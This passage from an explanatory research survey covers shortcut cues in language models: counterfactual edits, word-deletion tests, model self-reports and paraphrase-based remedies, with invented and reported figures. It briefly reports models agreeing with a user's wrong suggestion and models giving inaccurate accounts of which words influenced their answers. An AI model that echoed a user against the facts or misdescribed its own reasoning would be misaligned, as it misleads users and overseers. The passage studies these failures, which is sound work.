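A second experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to showing an error. They told models that someone had walked past or seen something, such as a shop or a poster, and asked for the person's likely gender. A passer-by's gender doesn't follow from the shops on the street. Yet when that thing was stereotypically female, such as a cosmetics store, 34.8% of the replies were "female", compared with 14.2% for controls such as walking down the street. Averaged over male and female stereotypes, passing by or seeing something shifted the replies 73% as much as taking part in it, such as by shopping at the store. The controls were not perfectly matched, and even neutral places and activities moved some models slightly towards "female".

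Even here, the prompt leaves the person's gender open and asks for a guess. The shift therefore shows that the shop influenced the reply, but not that it could override a clear statement. If the prompt also said that the passer-by was a man, the reply "female" would be the same kind of error as calling the favourable film review negative.

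## How can one show that a word, and not the passage, produced the answer?

To show that the phrase "a complete waste of time" caused the wrong answer to the film review, an experimenter has to change the text and see whether the answer changes. The wrong answer alone is not enough evidence, because the model may have misread the sentence that rejects the critics' view, or it may answer "negative" to almost every review.

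### Two edits to the same review

In the basic test, the experimenter changes the cue while keeping the meaning, and separately changes the meaning while keeping the cue. A model that relies on the passage should change its answer only when the meaning changes, and one that relies on the cue should do so only when the cue changes.

| Version | Text | Answer from the passage | Answer from the cue |
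|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Critics called it a complete waste of time. They were wrong, and I loved it. | positive | negative |
| Cue removed, verdict kept | I disagree with the critics about this film, and I loved it. | positive | positive |
| Verdict reversed, cue kept | Critics called it a complete waste of time. They were right, and I hated it. | negative | negative |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "negative" a probability of 80% for the original review, 15% when the critics' phrase is removed, and 85% when the reviewer's verdict is reversed. Removing the phrase lowers the probability by 65 points, while reversing the verdict raises it by only 5, which is the pattern a shortcut produces. If the model still answered "negative" without the phrase, the cause would be something else, perhaps a preference for the word "negative" or missing knowledge. Hu and colleagues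 checked for missing knowledge in TrapQA with separate factual probes.

The edits always change something besides the word being tested. The shortened review keeps the verdict but omits what the critics thought, and it is also easier to read. An edit of similar size elsewhere in the review gives a useful comparison. Each version also needs several runs because, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, a model can give different outputs for identical input.

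*The Model Says Walk* (2026) applies both kinds of edit to the car-wash question, with the car wash 100 metres away. Hiding, neutralising or contradicting the distance moved all seven models towards "drive". Changing the goal of getting the car cleaned had smaller effects in no consistent direction. The distance mattered 8.7 to 38 times as much as the goal when the edits contradicted the original text, but only 1.2 to 19 times as much when they replaced it with neutral wording.

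The paper therefore bases its conclusions on another comparison. It varies the distance, which needs no replacement text, for both the trip to the car wash and a trip to a coffee shop, which doesn't require a car. In all seven models, the preference for walking faded with distance along a similar curve for both trips. Six of the models switched to driving to the car wash only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although driving is right at any distance.

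### Accuracy on conflict items

To measure how often a model makes this mistake, an experimenter needs its accuracy on conflict items, reported separately from its accuracy on other items. Edits to one review cannot show this. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Items | Share of the test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cue and passage agree | 90% | 95% |
| Cue and passage conflict | 10% | 60% |
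| All items | 100% | 91.5% |

The overall figure is $0.9 \times 95 + 0.1 \times 60 = 91.5$, which hides the problem because only 10% of items are conflict items. A model that got all of them wrong would still score 85.5%. In a real case reported in *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a BERT model scored 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on one group of HANS items that break the shared-word rule.

A low score on conflict items still does not prove a shortcut, because these items may simply be harder. A review that quotes an opinion and rejects it gives the reader more to track than one that only praises the film. A fair comparison needs items with the same structure but no misleading cue, such as "My brother called it a film about trains. He was wrong, and I loved it."

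### What a gain from paraphrasing has to show

Claims about paraphrasing need the same comparison. If a model does better on reworded conflict items, the rewording may have removed the cue, or it may have made the text easier in general.

Let $q$ be the accuracy on items without a misleading cue, and let $s$ be the number of points that such a cue costs, so that accuracy on comparable conflict items is $q - s$. Write $q'$ and $s'$ for the same quantities after paraphrasing. The two gains are

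$$G_{\text{no cue}} = q' - q, \qquad G_{\text{conflict}} = (q' - q) + (s - s').$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$G_{\text{conflict}} - G_{\text{no cue}} = s - s',$$

which is the part of the gain that comes from weakening the cue. If both kinds of item gain equally, the paraphrase has made the text easier and the shortcut is as strong as before.

The next table, also invented, compares three paraphrases. Its last column assumes the earlier mix of 90% agreeing and 10% conflicting items. Items without a cue are a separate control.

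| Input | No cue | Cue conflicts | Cue agrees | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85 | 60 | 95 | 91.5 |
| Paraphrase removes the cue | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85.0 |
| Paraphrase makes the text easier but keeps the cue | 89 | 64 | 99 | 95.5 |
| Paraphrase keeps the cue and is no easier | 85 | 60 | 95 | 91.5 |

The paraphrase that removes the cue phrase has the lowest overall accuracy, because the phrase pointed to the right answer on 90% of items and the model can no longer use it. The paraphrase with the highest overall accuracy leaves the shortcut untouched. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether paraphrasing has removed a shortcut.

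Gains in percentage points can also mislead when the control items start at a higher accuracy than the conflict items. If the conflict items start at 60% and the control items at 90%, a paraphrase that halves the errors on both raises them to 80% and 95%. The extra 15 points on the conflict items could be mistaken for the effect of removing a shortcut, so the control items should start at about the same accuracy as the conflict items. A more direct control is to reword each conflict item twice, once freely and once with the misleading phrase left word for word. If only the free version raises accuracy, the phrase probably caused the errors.

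### Searching for cues with UNMASK

So far, the experimenter has had to know which cue to look for. Ravuru and Srivastava automate the search. They tested BERT and RoBERTa fine-tuned as classifiers, not prompted models, though the same edits would work on a prompted model. On MultiNLI, their system works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training examples without their labels and proposes patterns. For each pattern it writes a line of code that is true or false for any example. The line for negation checks whether the hypothesis contains any of 21 words, such as "no", "never" and "don't".
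2. After removing faulty and duplicate patterns, the system runs the rest on 5,000 examples. It keeps those that go with one label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. Of 625 proposals, it selected ten.
3. It takes the examples that contain a pattern but have a different label from the one the pattern predicts. These are conflict items. It checks whether the classifier gives the predicted label more often here than on examples without the pattern.
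4. GPT-4o edits examples so that the pattern disappears and the right label stays the same. The code confirms the removal. Another model, Qwen3-32B, labels the edited example without seeing the intended label, and GPT-4o revises edits that fail.

The last step measures causation. For an example $x$ and the label $y_k$ that the pattern predicts, the effect of an edit is

$$\Delta p = p(y_k \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y_k \mid x).$$

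A pattern counts as a cause if the average probability falls by more than 3 points and the fall is statistically significant. The table shows five of the ten patterns. The odds ratio measures how much the pattern raises the odds of its label in the data.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average $\Delta p$ (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT and RoBERTa |
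| Hypothesis more than 1.5 times as long as the premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| Negation in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT and RoBERTa |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT only |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

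The test confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. Retraining BERT to rely less on the confirmed patterns raised its overall HANS accuracy from 52.4% to as much as 65.0%, which supports the conclusion that BERT had relied on them. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from this task and from toxic-comment detection, and found that 94 had kept the right label.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from the last row that a model may ignore even a very strong correlation in its training data. The evidence is weak. The average fall of 7.4 points is close to the 7.9 for negation, but it comes from 27 edited examples, compared with 421 for negation. They estimate that the test had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of this size.

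The results for film reviews are also hard to interpret. Removing words such as "terrible" or "excellent" changed the probabilities by less than one point on average, and the test confirmed none of the patterns. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this because sentiment words are what the task measures, but a model that used those words as evidence should become less sure without them. More likely, the rest of the review supported the same verdict. The edits had to preserve that verdict, and the reviews in one of the two datasets average 231 words, which leaves plenty of other evidence for it. The results are therefore weak evidence about reviews in which the phrase and the verdict disagree.

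In the toxic comments, removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" lowered the probability most for BERT, by 66.8 points, but insults are surely relevant to whether a comment is toxic. Removing religious words lowered it by 43.0 points, which is more worrying because mentioning a religion doesn't make a comment toxic. These figures may overstate the effect of each pattern, since the edits often removed several patterns at once. The test can show that a model uses a pattern, but a person still has to judge whether the model should use it.

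### Why a near-synonym does not count as removal

The instructions forbid GPT-4o to replace a listed word with a near-synonym that is not on the list. Ravuru and Srivastava do not justify this rule, but it makes sense because the word list is only a proxy for the cue. If an edit replaces "a complete waste of time" with "an utter bore", code that searches for the original phrase will count the cue as removed, but the model may react to the new phrase just as it did to the old one. The answer then stays the same, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the cue had no influence. A paraphrase that makes such a swap can fail as a remedy for the same reason.

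The rule is hard to enforce. In the example Ravuru and Srivastava use to illustrate their method, the original hypothesis is that "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples" in Nepal may take the pagoda form. In the edited version, they "cannot" use it. The code treats the negation as removed because its list of negation words contains "can't" but not "cannot".

*Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) adds stricter checks. When the cue is a person's profession, an automatic check rejects edits that leave a profession word in the text or add a banned substitute title. The edited text must also be between 75% and 130% of the original length. The editing model can mark an edit as impossible, which would sometimes be the right response to the film review, because reporting that critics hated a film is difficult without negative words, and an edit may have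 to drop their opinion altogether.

### Leaving out one word at a time

An experimenter with no particular cue in mind can delete each word in turn. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, use this to measure a word's influence on a whole response, including the written reasoning before the answer. The model first responds to the full prompt $X$. The program then deletes one prompt word and measures how probable the same response has become, without generating a new one. If the response $R$ consists of $n$ word pieces, its average log-probability per piece under a prompt $C$ is

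$$L(C) = \frac{\log P(R \mid C)}{n}.$$

With $X^{\setminus k}$ for the prompt without word $k$, the influence of that word is

$$\Delta_k = \left| L(X^{\setminus k}) - L(X) \right|.$$

Jiang and colleagues treat a value of 0.1 as substantial. At that value, the probability of each word piece changes by about 10% on average, so the probability of a 100-piece response in its exact wording changes by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The model might still reach the same answer in different words.

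A prompt of 100 words needs 100 scores, which the program can compute in one batch. On arithmetic problems, a small Qwen model took 3.4 seconds to respond, and scoring took 1.9 seconds. A Gemma model took 19.3 seconds to respond, and scoring took 13.6 seconds. Each time is an average over only five problems. Testing every word of the reasoning against every earlier word is much slower, since 200 words form 19,900 pairs.

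A word can strongly influence an answer without being misleading. When Jiang and colleagues suppressed the most influential prompt word in each arithmetic problem, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 44.2%. The suppressed word was probably often a number needed to solve the problem.

### What deletion can miss

Deleting a word often leaves broken text. Removing "is" from "This movie is great" gives "This movie great" (*Finding Structure in Language Models*, 2024), and removing "waste" from the film review leaves "a complete of time". If the answer then changes, the broken sentence may be the cause, rather than the loss of that particular word. *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020) compared texts using their numerical representations and found that those with words removed were about twice as far from ordinary text as those with a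 whole sentence removed. Putting a fixed filler in the gap doesn't solve the problem, according to *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020), because the filler is unnatural too.

Deleting a word can also remove information the model needs. In *PARADISE*, Uzunoğlu, Safa and Şahin (2024) asked models to match a goal, such as "Stop Eating Fast Food", with the right piece of advice. Deleting the words that a goal shared with the candidate answers lowered accuracy by 5% to 15% for prompted models and by 15% to 20% for fine-tuned ones. The models may have been matching words, but the deletions also damaged the text. One edited tip begins "Beating a addiction", which is ungrammatical and no longer mentions food. Replacing the shared words with synonyms lowered the fine-tuned models' accuracy by only about 10%, even though the automatic replacement turned "fast food" into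 "flying food".

Deleting one word at a time also fails when several words have the same effect. The 2021 paper *Double Trouble* gives the example of the review "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." The classifier predicts "positive" with full confidence whichever word is deleted, so no word appears to matter. If a review calls a film both "boring" and "a complete waste of time", deleting either description leaves the other. Testing pairs of words would catch this, but a 100-word review has 4,950 pairs to test.

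### Asking the model

Asking a model which words affected its answer is simpler than testing by deletion, but its reports can be wrong. Jiang and colleagues tested such reports in four open models. They deleted single words from the models' written reasoning and collected the cases in which this changed the most likely next word. They then asked the same model whether deleting that word would change the next one. In these cases, the models wrongly answered "no" 10.7% to 79.7% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions.

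Some of these changes are slight. In one example, the most likely next word was "complete", at 14.4%. Deleting an "and" 17 words earlier reduced the probability of "complete" to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word, at 12.1%. Such a change does not necessarily affect the final answer.

Jiang and colleagues also asked the models about prompt words with an influence of at least 0.1 on the whole response. The table shows how often the models answered that the response did not depend on such a word.

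| Model | Arithmetic (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Academic subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 30.0% | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 38.5% | 18.0% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.7% | 26.5% | 41.2% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 10.1% | 19.8% | 9.1% |

These rates are weaker evidence of mistaken self-reports. The instructions described words such as "the" and "and" as almost always filler, which encouraged the models to answer "no". The question was also whether the response used the word's value or specific meaning, and a word can change the probability of a response without being used in that way. The 25.0% for Qwen-3.5-9B is based on only eight words.

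When models report which words affected their answers, they may be reporting which words ought to matter. Team members judged 150 words in the reasoning, all of which Qwen-3.5-4B had wrongly dismissed, and found 87% of them unnecessary to the step in question. GPT-5.6 and a Gemini model, given the same questions, also largely agreed with the models' verdicts. A model's report about itself may therefore be much like an outside reader's judgement.

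*Would this change your answer?* (2026) offers similar evidence. It gave models questions with hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" and asked whether removing the hint would change their answer. Running the models with and without the hint showed whether their predictions were correct. Training the models to make such predictions on other material improved their accuracy, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted from the transcript alone.

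Self-reports still carry some information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted a model's behaviour better after reading its explanations. With explanations from the best models, they corrected about a third of their wrong predictions. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for a minimal edit that would change their own answer. Larger models succeeded more often. Such edits are easy to check. If a model proposes removing the critics' phrase from the film review, the experimenter can run the edited review and see whether the answer changes.

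## How is paraphrasing the input supposed to remove the shortcut?

Paraphrasing rewords the input before the model answers. If the new text keeps the meaning but drops the misleading phrase, the model has to rely on the rest of the passage. An experimenter can use the same kind of edit on a review to test whether a phrase caused a wrong answer.

The result depends on what happens to the phrase. Here are two ways to reword the film review:

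- "Critics dismissed it as a total waste of time. They were mistaken, and I loved it."
- "Critics disliked it, wrongly. I loved it."

Both paraphrases keep the reviewer's verdict. The longer one changes several words but leaves "waste of time" in place, so a model that links those words with bad reviews will probably still answer "negative". The shorter one drops the phrase but uses "disliked", which is also a negative word, so it may not remove the cue completely.

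Common paraphrasing techniques can easily leave a phrase unchanged. *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance* (2025) gives its paraphraser four techniques: use synonyms, change word forms, restructure the sentence, or change the conjunctions. Changing the conjunction might produce "Although critics called it a complete waste of time, I loved it", which repeats the cue exactly. Using synonyms is the most likely to change the phrase, but it may only replace "complete" with "total".

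Some cues are also part of the facts, so a faithful paraphrase has to keep them. In the car-wash question, a paraphraser could replace "50 metres away" with "just down the road", but the reader would still learn that the car wash is close, which is what suggests walking.

### What to reword

A prompt has several parts, and rewording each of them could affect a different shortcut.

| Part of the prompt | What rewording could weaken | What it leaves in place |
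|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Errors that depend on how the prompt states the task | Every phrase in the review |
| Demonstrations | A pattern in the examples, such as "waste of time" in every negative one | Associations from training |
| Passage | The link between a phrase in the passage and an answer | A general preference for one answer word |
| Question | A cue or an ambiguity in the question's wording | Cues in the passage |

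Rewording the passage is the most direct option for the film review. Once the phrase is gone, it no longer matters whether the model learned the link from its training text, fine-tuning or the demonstrations. Anyone who rewords only the demonstrations has to be thorough, because in the planted-trigger experiments a trigger in one of eight demonstrations was enough to mislead the model.

### Rewording once before answering

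The simplest procedure rewrites the input once. Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, do this in two steps:

1. The model receives the whole prompt and an instruction to extract the unbiased part, without the user's opinion, along with the question.
2. The model answers from the extracted text alone, without the original.

LLaMA-2-70B-chat answered 200 trivia prompts that included a user's opinion. One asked which American actor also performs with the band Dogstar and added, "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure." The model agreed with the user, but after the prompt was rewritten to remove the opinion, it correctly named Keanu Reeves. Overall accuracy rose from 62.8% to 80.3%, close to the 82.0% it reached when the prompts contained no opinion. Rewriting also removed correct suggestions, so the model lost the advantage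 they had given it.

These opinions were easy to cut because they were separate from the question. In the film review, the model first has to recognise that "a complete waste of time" is not the reviewer's opinion, which it failed to do when it answered "negative". Doing this as a separate step may help, but the model could also cut "they were wrong" and keep the critics' phrase. Weston and Sukhbaatar describe a variant that keeps the original next to the rewrite, in case the rewrite loses something important. They warn that the misleading text may then still affect the answer.

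Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrase and Respond*, reword the question to make it clearer rather than to remove a shortcut. They found that GPT-4 sometimes took "even month" to mean a month with an even number of days, and they have the model restate such questions before answering. In their two-step version, one model expands the question while keeping all its information, and the same or another model then receives both versions. This can resolve an ambiguity, but it doesn't remove a cue, because the original wording stays in the prompt.

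### Voting over several rewordings

A single rewrite may happen to keep the cue, so another procedure uses several. Li, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DAIL*, proceed as follows:

1. The model paraphrases the test item up to four times, with an instruction to preserve its sentiment or meaning.
2. It answers the original and each paraphrase in separate few-shot prompts.
3. The most common answer wins.

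Li and colleagues use paraphrases because they think a model may do better on text it wrote itself. To test this, they had ChatGPT and PaLM 2 vote over each other's paraphrases. Accuracy was lower than with the models' own paraphrases in 11 of 16 comparisons. Replacing the original with a single paraphrase, without a vote, did not clearly improve accuracy.

Li and colleagues' main example is the review "A well acted and well intentioned snoozer", whose correct label is negative. ChatGPT labeled the original neutral but three of its four paraphrases negative, so the majority vote across all five was correct. All four paraphrases kept the praise for the acting, so the vote did not work by removing a misleading compliment. One of the successful paraphrases replaced "snoozer" with "quite dull" and introduced the praise with "although". Li and colleagues credit the "although" for making the contrast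 explicit, so this paraphrase seems to have made the text easier to classify.

*Self-consistency* is a related method that also takes a vote, using several chains of reasoning sampled for the same input. It can correct occasional reasoning errors, but every chain starts from text that contains the cue.

### When voting helps and when it hurts

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 30% of conflict items right when the cue is present and 90% when it is gone. If a rewording keeps the cue with probability $k$, its expected accuracy is

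$$a = 0.3k + 0.9(1-k).$$

With five independent rewordings and two possible answers, the vote is right when at least three of the five answers are right:

$$V = \sum_{j=3}^{5} \binom{5}{j} a^j (1-a)^{5-j}.$$

| Chance that a rewording keeps the cue | Accuracy with one rewording | Accuracy with a vote of five |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 72% | 86% |
| 50% | 60% | 68% |
| 90% | 36% | 25% |
| 100% | 30% | 16% |

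When the cue survives 30% of the time, one rewording raises accuracy from 30% to 72%, and the vote raises it to 86%. If the cue survives 90% of the time, one rewording still helps a little, but the vote lowers accuracy to 25%, below the 30% for the original text. Voting makes the more likely outcome, right or wrong, even more likely, so here it beats a single rewording only if the cue survives less than two thirds of the time.

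Voting can work with a less accurate model when there are many possible answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the correct answer can still win the vote when a model is only 30% accurate, if the wrong answers are scattered. A shortcut makes such scatter unlikely because it draws the wrong answers towards the same label.

Li and colleagues include the original text in the vote, which adds a version that certainly contains the cue. With four rewordings that each keep the cue 30% of the time, plus the original, the vote is right 76% of the time instead of 86%.

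The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, a paraphraser that keeps "waste of time" once is likely to keep it again. Suppose all five rewordings keep the cue for 30% of reviews, and none do for the rest. The vote is then only 74% accurate, because it is usually wrong on the reviews that keep the cue. If the five answers are also always right or wrong together, the vote is exactly as accurate as a single rewording.

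Correlated errors also make agreement less informative. Li and colleagues suggest measuring confidence by the share of matching votes, which they found rose with accuracy on ordinary test items. But if five rewordings all contain the same cue, the model can give the same wrong answer to all five.

### Choosing the most familiar wording

A third procedure looks for the wording that is most familiar to the task model. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns a high probability to each successive piece of a text. For a text of $m$ pieces, it is

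$$\mathrm{PPL} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{1}{P(x_i \mid x_{<i})}\right)^{1/m},$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the text before piece $x_i$. If every piece has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10.

One could write many paraphrases and pick the one with the lowest perplexity. In *monotonic paraphrasing*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting*, instead use the task model's probabilities while the paraphrase is being written:

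1. The paraphraser receives the original text and a request to paraphrase it, and gives each possible next piece a probability.
2. The task model gives each piece its own probability, based only on the new wording so far.
3. The program combines the two and adds the piece with the highest score.
4. It repeats this until the paraphrase is complete.

Let $w$ be a possible next piece, $g$ the new wording so far, and $o$ the original text with the request to paraphrase it. The score is

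$$\alpha \log P_{\text{task}}(w \mid g) + (1-\alpha) \log P_{\text{para}}(w \mid o, g).$$

The paraphraser keeps the text close to the original meaning, and the task model favours familiar wording. A larger $\alpha$ gives familiarity more weight. Liu and colleagues used the same model in both roles. They also tried a search version, which keeps the several partial paraphrases with the lowest perplexity at each step.

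They reworded the task instructions, not the passages, and tested them on seven classification tasks with 1,000 examples each. The table shows Mistral-7B's averages across the seven tasks with the step-by-step version.

| Instruction | Perplexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.5 | 68.7% |
| Ordinary paraphrase | 43.8 | 64.8% |
| Monotonic, $\alpha = 0.3$ | 13.0 | 70.3% |
| Monotonic, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 11.9 | 71.4% |
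| Monotonic, $\alpha = 0.6$ | 10.6 | 71.3% |
| Monotonic, $\alpha = 0.7$ | 4.9 | 51.1% |

Ordinary paraphrasing made the instructions less familiar and lowered accuracy. Monotonic paraphrasing raised accuracy by 2.6 points at $\alpha = 0.5$ but produced nonsense at 0.7. When familiarity was given too much weight, one instruction to classify sentiment became a question about the remainder when 101 is divided by 10.

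A second model, Starling-7B, gained 1.9 points on average at $\alpha = 0.5$. All of the gain came from one task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, where accuracy rose from 55.2% to 69.6%. Average accuracy on the other six tasks fell slightly.

Liu and colleagues also tested the Alpaca model on instructions with deliberate typing errors. The errors lowered its accuracy from 56.7% to 51.0% without paraphrasing, but only from 65.9% to 65.8% with monotonic paraphrasing. Cleaning up a garbled instruction makes the task easier to follow, but these results do not show that the method removes a cue from a passage.

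Applied to the film review, the method could even favour the cue. Suppose the paraphrase so far is "Critics dismissed it as a total", with these invented probabilities for the next word:

| Next word | Paraphraser | Task model | Combined, $\alpha = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| failure | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| waste | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The last column is the square root of the product of the two probabilities, which gives the same ranking as the formula. The paraphraser alone would produce "failure", but "waste" has the higher combined score because "a total waste" is the more familiar phrase. Liu and colleagues observed that ordinary paraphrasing tends to introduce new vocabulary, while their method often keeps the original words. Keeping them helps preserve an instruction's meaning but makes a misleading phrase more likely to remain.

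The method also needs the task model's probabilities at every step, so it doesn't work with models such as ChatGPT that don't give users those probabilities.

### Rewriting in the style of known examples

*In-context rewriting* makes an unfamiliar input look more like text the task model already handles well. O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, use this procedure:

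1. Choose 16 unlabelled examples from the task model's usual data, balanced across the labels.
2. Ask a paraphraser to rewrite the input as if it were one of them, changing details if necessary.
3. Produce four rewrites and have the task model answer these and the original.
4. Take the most common answer, or average the probabilities and choose the highest.

The method improved two fine-tuned classifiers but did little or nothing for Falcon-7B, the one few-shot prompted model in the study. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the method to deliberately corrupted inputs by showing the paraphraser examples of the corruption and asking it to correct them.

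Rewriting the input in a familiar style could help if unusual wording makes a model rely on a cue. But most familiar reviews containing "waste of time" are negative, so rewriting the film review to be more typical could keep the phrase, or even remove the reviewer's disagreement with the critics. Allowing the rewrite to change details adds to the risk of changing the review's meaning.

Rewriting every input also takes a lot of computation. O'Brien and colleagues tried rewriting only the inputs on which the classifier was uncertain. This cut the number of rewritten inputs by 58% on average and preserved much of the gain. But this approach could miss errors caused by the shortcut, because a strong cue can make a model confident in the wrong answer.

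### Edits aimed at a known cue

A general paraphrase may or may not remove the cue. If the cue is known, the rewrite can target it directly. *Test-Time Fairness and Robustness in Large Language Models* (2024) has a model hide an attribute, such as a person's gender, and then insert a randomly chosen value for it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* instead creates a version of the input for every possible value of the cue and averages the model's predictions over them.

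The second paper tested this on maths solutions, each followed by a user's opinion of whether it was correct. The test set was arranged so that the opinion was usually misleading. Six models without task-specific fine-tuning ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one only 11% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. Averaging equally over three versions of the opinion ("correct", "incorrect" and "unsure") raised this to 61%, revealing a modest ability to judge the solutions.

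This works because changing the user's opinion does not change whether the solution is correct. In the film review, however, the meaning of "they were wrong" depends on what the critics said, so the editor would have to remove both the critics' opinion and the reply to it, leaving only "I loved it".

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) describes a more drastic edit, replacing event names in logic problems with random strings such as "xvua". The strings have no familiar associations, and the logical structure stays the same. This edit wouldn't work on a review, because the review's verdict depends on what its words mean.

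## How much does paraphrasing improve answers?

General paraphrasing usually improves accuracy by 5 percentage points or less, and in several experiments accuracy fell. None of the studies in this section planted a misleading cue or scored conflict items separately, so their results show whether rewording helps a model in general, not whether it weakens a shortcut. Testing that would require a comparison with matched items that have no cue. Edits aimed at a known cue, such as cutting a user's opinion out of trivia prompts, have produced larger gains, but the instructions for those edits specified what to remove.

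### A single paraphrase

Much of the evidence comes from school mathematics. In *Paraphrase and Solve*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024; not the team that studied topics as cues) asked GPT-3.5 to paraphrase word problems from the GSM8K dataset. GPT-3.5 then tried to solve each original and each paraphrase 40 times. The share of correct answers is the problem's *solve rate*.

In the most striking example, paraphrasing raised the solve rate from 5% to 100%. Across the problems, 11.7% of paraphrases raised the solve rate by more than 25 points, but 13% lowered it by more than 25 points. A few large gains are therefore poor evidence that paraphrasing helps, since large drops were about as common.

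A shortcut would tend to produce the same wrong answer each time, so these changes don't look much like the removal of one. In the example that went from 5% to 100%, the most common wrong answer to the original made up only 20% of the total.

### Voting over paraphrases in mathematics

Zhou and colleagues next tested voting over paraphrases. The baseline was a vote over 40 answers to the original problem. They compared it with votes over 40 answers divided among one, two, four or eight paraphrases, so any gain had to come from the new wording and not from extra attempts. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent on four sets of maths problems.

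| Text that the model answered | GSM8K | AQuA | MATH | MMLU (maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.3 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| One paraphrase | 72.2 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 48.4 |
| Two paraphrases | 76.0 | 65.8 | 56.5 | 52.8 |
| Four paraphrases | 77.7 | 67.3 | 57.5 | 56.0 |
| Eight paraphrases | 79.3 | 68.1 | 59.5 | 55.6 |

A single paraphrase lowered accuracy on every set, by 3.5 to 4.4 points. Eight paraphrases raised it by 0.5 to 3.0 points. Each sample had at most 300 problems, so the 3-point gain on GSM8K amounts to nine problems. LLaMA-2-70B showed the same pattern on three of the sets. On MATH, however, a single paraphrase raised its accuracy from 10.5% to 24.6%, an outlier among these results.

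Zhou and colleagues emphasise the gains on "hard" problems, which they define as those the model solved at most 50% of the time in the original wording. On GSM8K, the vote over eight paraphrases raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on hard problems from 24.5% to 39.4%. This comparison favours paraphrasing, because problems counted as hard only if the model did badly on the original wording. On the other problems, most answers to the original wording were right, so the baseline vote scored 100% and paraphrasing could not improve on that.

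With a single paraphrase, accuracy on the hard problems rose from 24.5% to 27.7%, but total accuracy dropped by 4 points. The overall figures imply that accuracy on the other problems fell from 100% to between 92% and 93%. Testing paraphrasing only on film reviews that a model got wrong could likewise miss a loss of accuracy on the reviews it got right.

The team also tried to improve the paraphrases by giving the model eight examples that had each raised a problem's solve rate by at least 30 points. With eight paraphrases per problem, this added another 0.5 to 1.6 points for GPT-3.5. Finding the examples requires problems with known answers, so the method had information that the baseline lacked. To make the comparison fairer, the team gave both methods four worked solutions. GPT-3.5 still gained 2 to 6 points. GPT-4 gained nothing on GSM8K, where it already scored 98%, and 2 to 4 points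 on the other sets. Each GPT-4 score comes from 100 problems, so those gains amount to two to four more problems solved per set.

Paraphrases by GPT-4 generally helped GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 more than their own did. In the experiments with ChatGPT and PaLM 2, though, the models mostly did better with their own paraphrases. This may be because a stronger model is better at restating a maths problem clearly, a skill that matters less for a one-sentence review.

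### Using paraphrases to find a faulty step

Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Cracks*, use paraphrases to locate the point at which a written solution goes wrong. Their method has five steps:

1. The model solves the original question step by step.
2. It writes several paraphrases of the question, usually four. The program places each paraphrase before the finished solution and checks which word piece the model would now choose at each position.
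3. The program finds the positions where this choice differs from the solution and picks the one with the largest difference.
4. It cuts the solution off there and tries ten different pieces in that position. For each piece, the model completes the solution once for the original question and once for each paraphrase.
5. The program chooses the piece for which the most paraphrases give the same answer as the original question.

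For the piece $a_i$ at position $i$ and the paraphrase $q_n$, the difference in step 3 is

$$\Delta_{q_n}(a_i) = \max_w P(w \mid q_n, a_{<i}) - P(a_i \mid q_n, a_{<i}),$$

where $a_{<i}$ is the solution up to that point. Suppose the solution says "subtracting", but after reading a paraphrase the model gives "adding" a probability of 60% and "subtracting" 15%. The difference is 0.45, so this position is a good candidate for the error.

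The next table separates the effects of the different parts for Llama-3.1-8B. The first four sets contain maths problems, and ARC contains science questions.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | Math500 | SVAMP | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer to the original | 77.40 | 28.00 | 31.00 | 83.00 | 58.91 |
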